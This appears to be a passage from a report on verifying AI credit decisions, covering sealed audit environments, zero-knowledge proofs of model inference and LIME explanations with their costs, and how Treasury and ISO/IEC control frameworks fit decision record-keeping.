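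In a sealed test environment, the lender loads the model and the auditor loads the cases onto an isolated machine that releases only agreed results, such as scores and reasons. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying it, which gives the auditor evidence of which model ran. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast, but it requires trusting the chip's maker. The lender will also want to limit the number of cases, since someone with enough answers could build an approximate copy of the model.

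The third way is a cryptographic proof. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each decision, it then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation used the committed weights and followed the agreed steps, without revealing anything else about the weights.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer et al., 2025) applies this to LIME. LIME relies on random variants of the applicant, so a dishonest lender could redraw them until it liked the explanation. To prevent this, the lender commits to one random number, the customer supplies another, and the two together determine the variants. The proof covers the model's predictions on the variants and the fitted explanation. On credit and income data with 14 to 23 inputs, the lender needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof on a server with 64 processors. The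 customer needed 0.12 seconds to check the 13-kilobyte proof.

Those networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees, so a credit model with several hundred trees would be a much larger job. Converting the networks to the number format that the proofs require also lowered accuracy by about 1%. The main limit is one of principle, because a lender can train a biased model to produce harmless-looking LIME explanations, and ExpProof will certify them. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this requires a proof of training as well. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, showing that a model was trained on a committed dataset. An auditor would still have to judge whether the dataset was sound.

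Proofs for language models cost far more.

| System | Model | Reported time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof (LIME explanation) | Network with two layers of 16 units | Up to 1.5 minutes | 0.12 seconds |
| zkLLM (one run of the model) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLM (one pass over 2,048 tokens) | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes | – |
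| zkAgent (generated text) | GPT-2 | 0.3 seconds per token | – |
| Attestable (generated text) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 seconds per token | – |

The Llama-2 figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The last three rows come from Xia and colleagues, who warn that such results are not directly comparable because the hardware and security levels differ. The Attestable figure is a vendor's claim that has not been peer-reviewed. If it is accurate, proving a 200-token credit memo would take about four seconds.

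These language-model proofs cover the model's output, not explanations of it. A LIME explanation with 300 variants would need 300 runs of the model. At 388 seconds each, that would take more than 32 hours for one decision. A lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* cuts checking to 12 milliseconds, but its proofs are 3.4 megabytes and include some of the model's weights, so it is less suitable for a secret model.

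For now, proofs are realistic for small credit models and for the occasional disputed decision. A regulator that can compel access gets more from a sealed environment, where it can also test for discrimination. Proofs would help customers and consumer groups most, since they cannot compel access. A proof does not show that the applicant's utilisation was 80%, so somebody still has to check the inputs.

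### Where existing control lists fit

A bank can base its record-keeping on the US Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The framework consists of a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI, a matrix of 230 control objectives, a guidebook, and a reference guide of more than 400 pages with examples of evidence. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the controls cover the origin of data, independent validation, drift, and whether an auditor can trace how a decision was made. The law firm expects examiners to ask which system enforces a control and what evidence shows that the control works, and thinks a system log will persuade them more than a policy document.

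The framework is not mandatory, and institutions set their own thresholds for explainability. Grant Thornton lists companion documents from the Treasury, one of which is meant to help firms meet explainability objectives. The Cyber Risk Institute, which hosts the framework, has urged the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, to refer to it in its own guidance. Parts of the framework are out of date: KPMG lists SR 11-7, which has been withdrawn, among the framework's main references. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve describes a model inventory and documentation that help a bank keep operating and track recommendations, but neither the inventory nor the documentation is a record of individual decisions.

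ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and firms can be certified against it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the standard's clauses on documentation, risk treatment and monitoring to the Act's record-keeping duties, and adds ISO/IEC 24970 for operational logs. A separate technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers objectives and approaches for explainability.

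An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, so a bank can hold one and still be unable to reproduce a particular refusal. The bank could also log the path to every decision without keeping the SHAP reference or the random seed. It can fix this by adding the eight fields and the results of its latest replay to the evidence it keeps for its logging controls.
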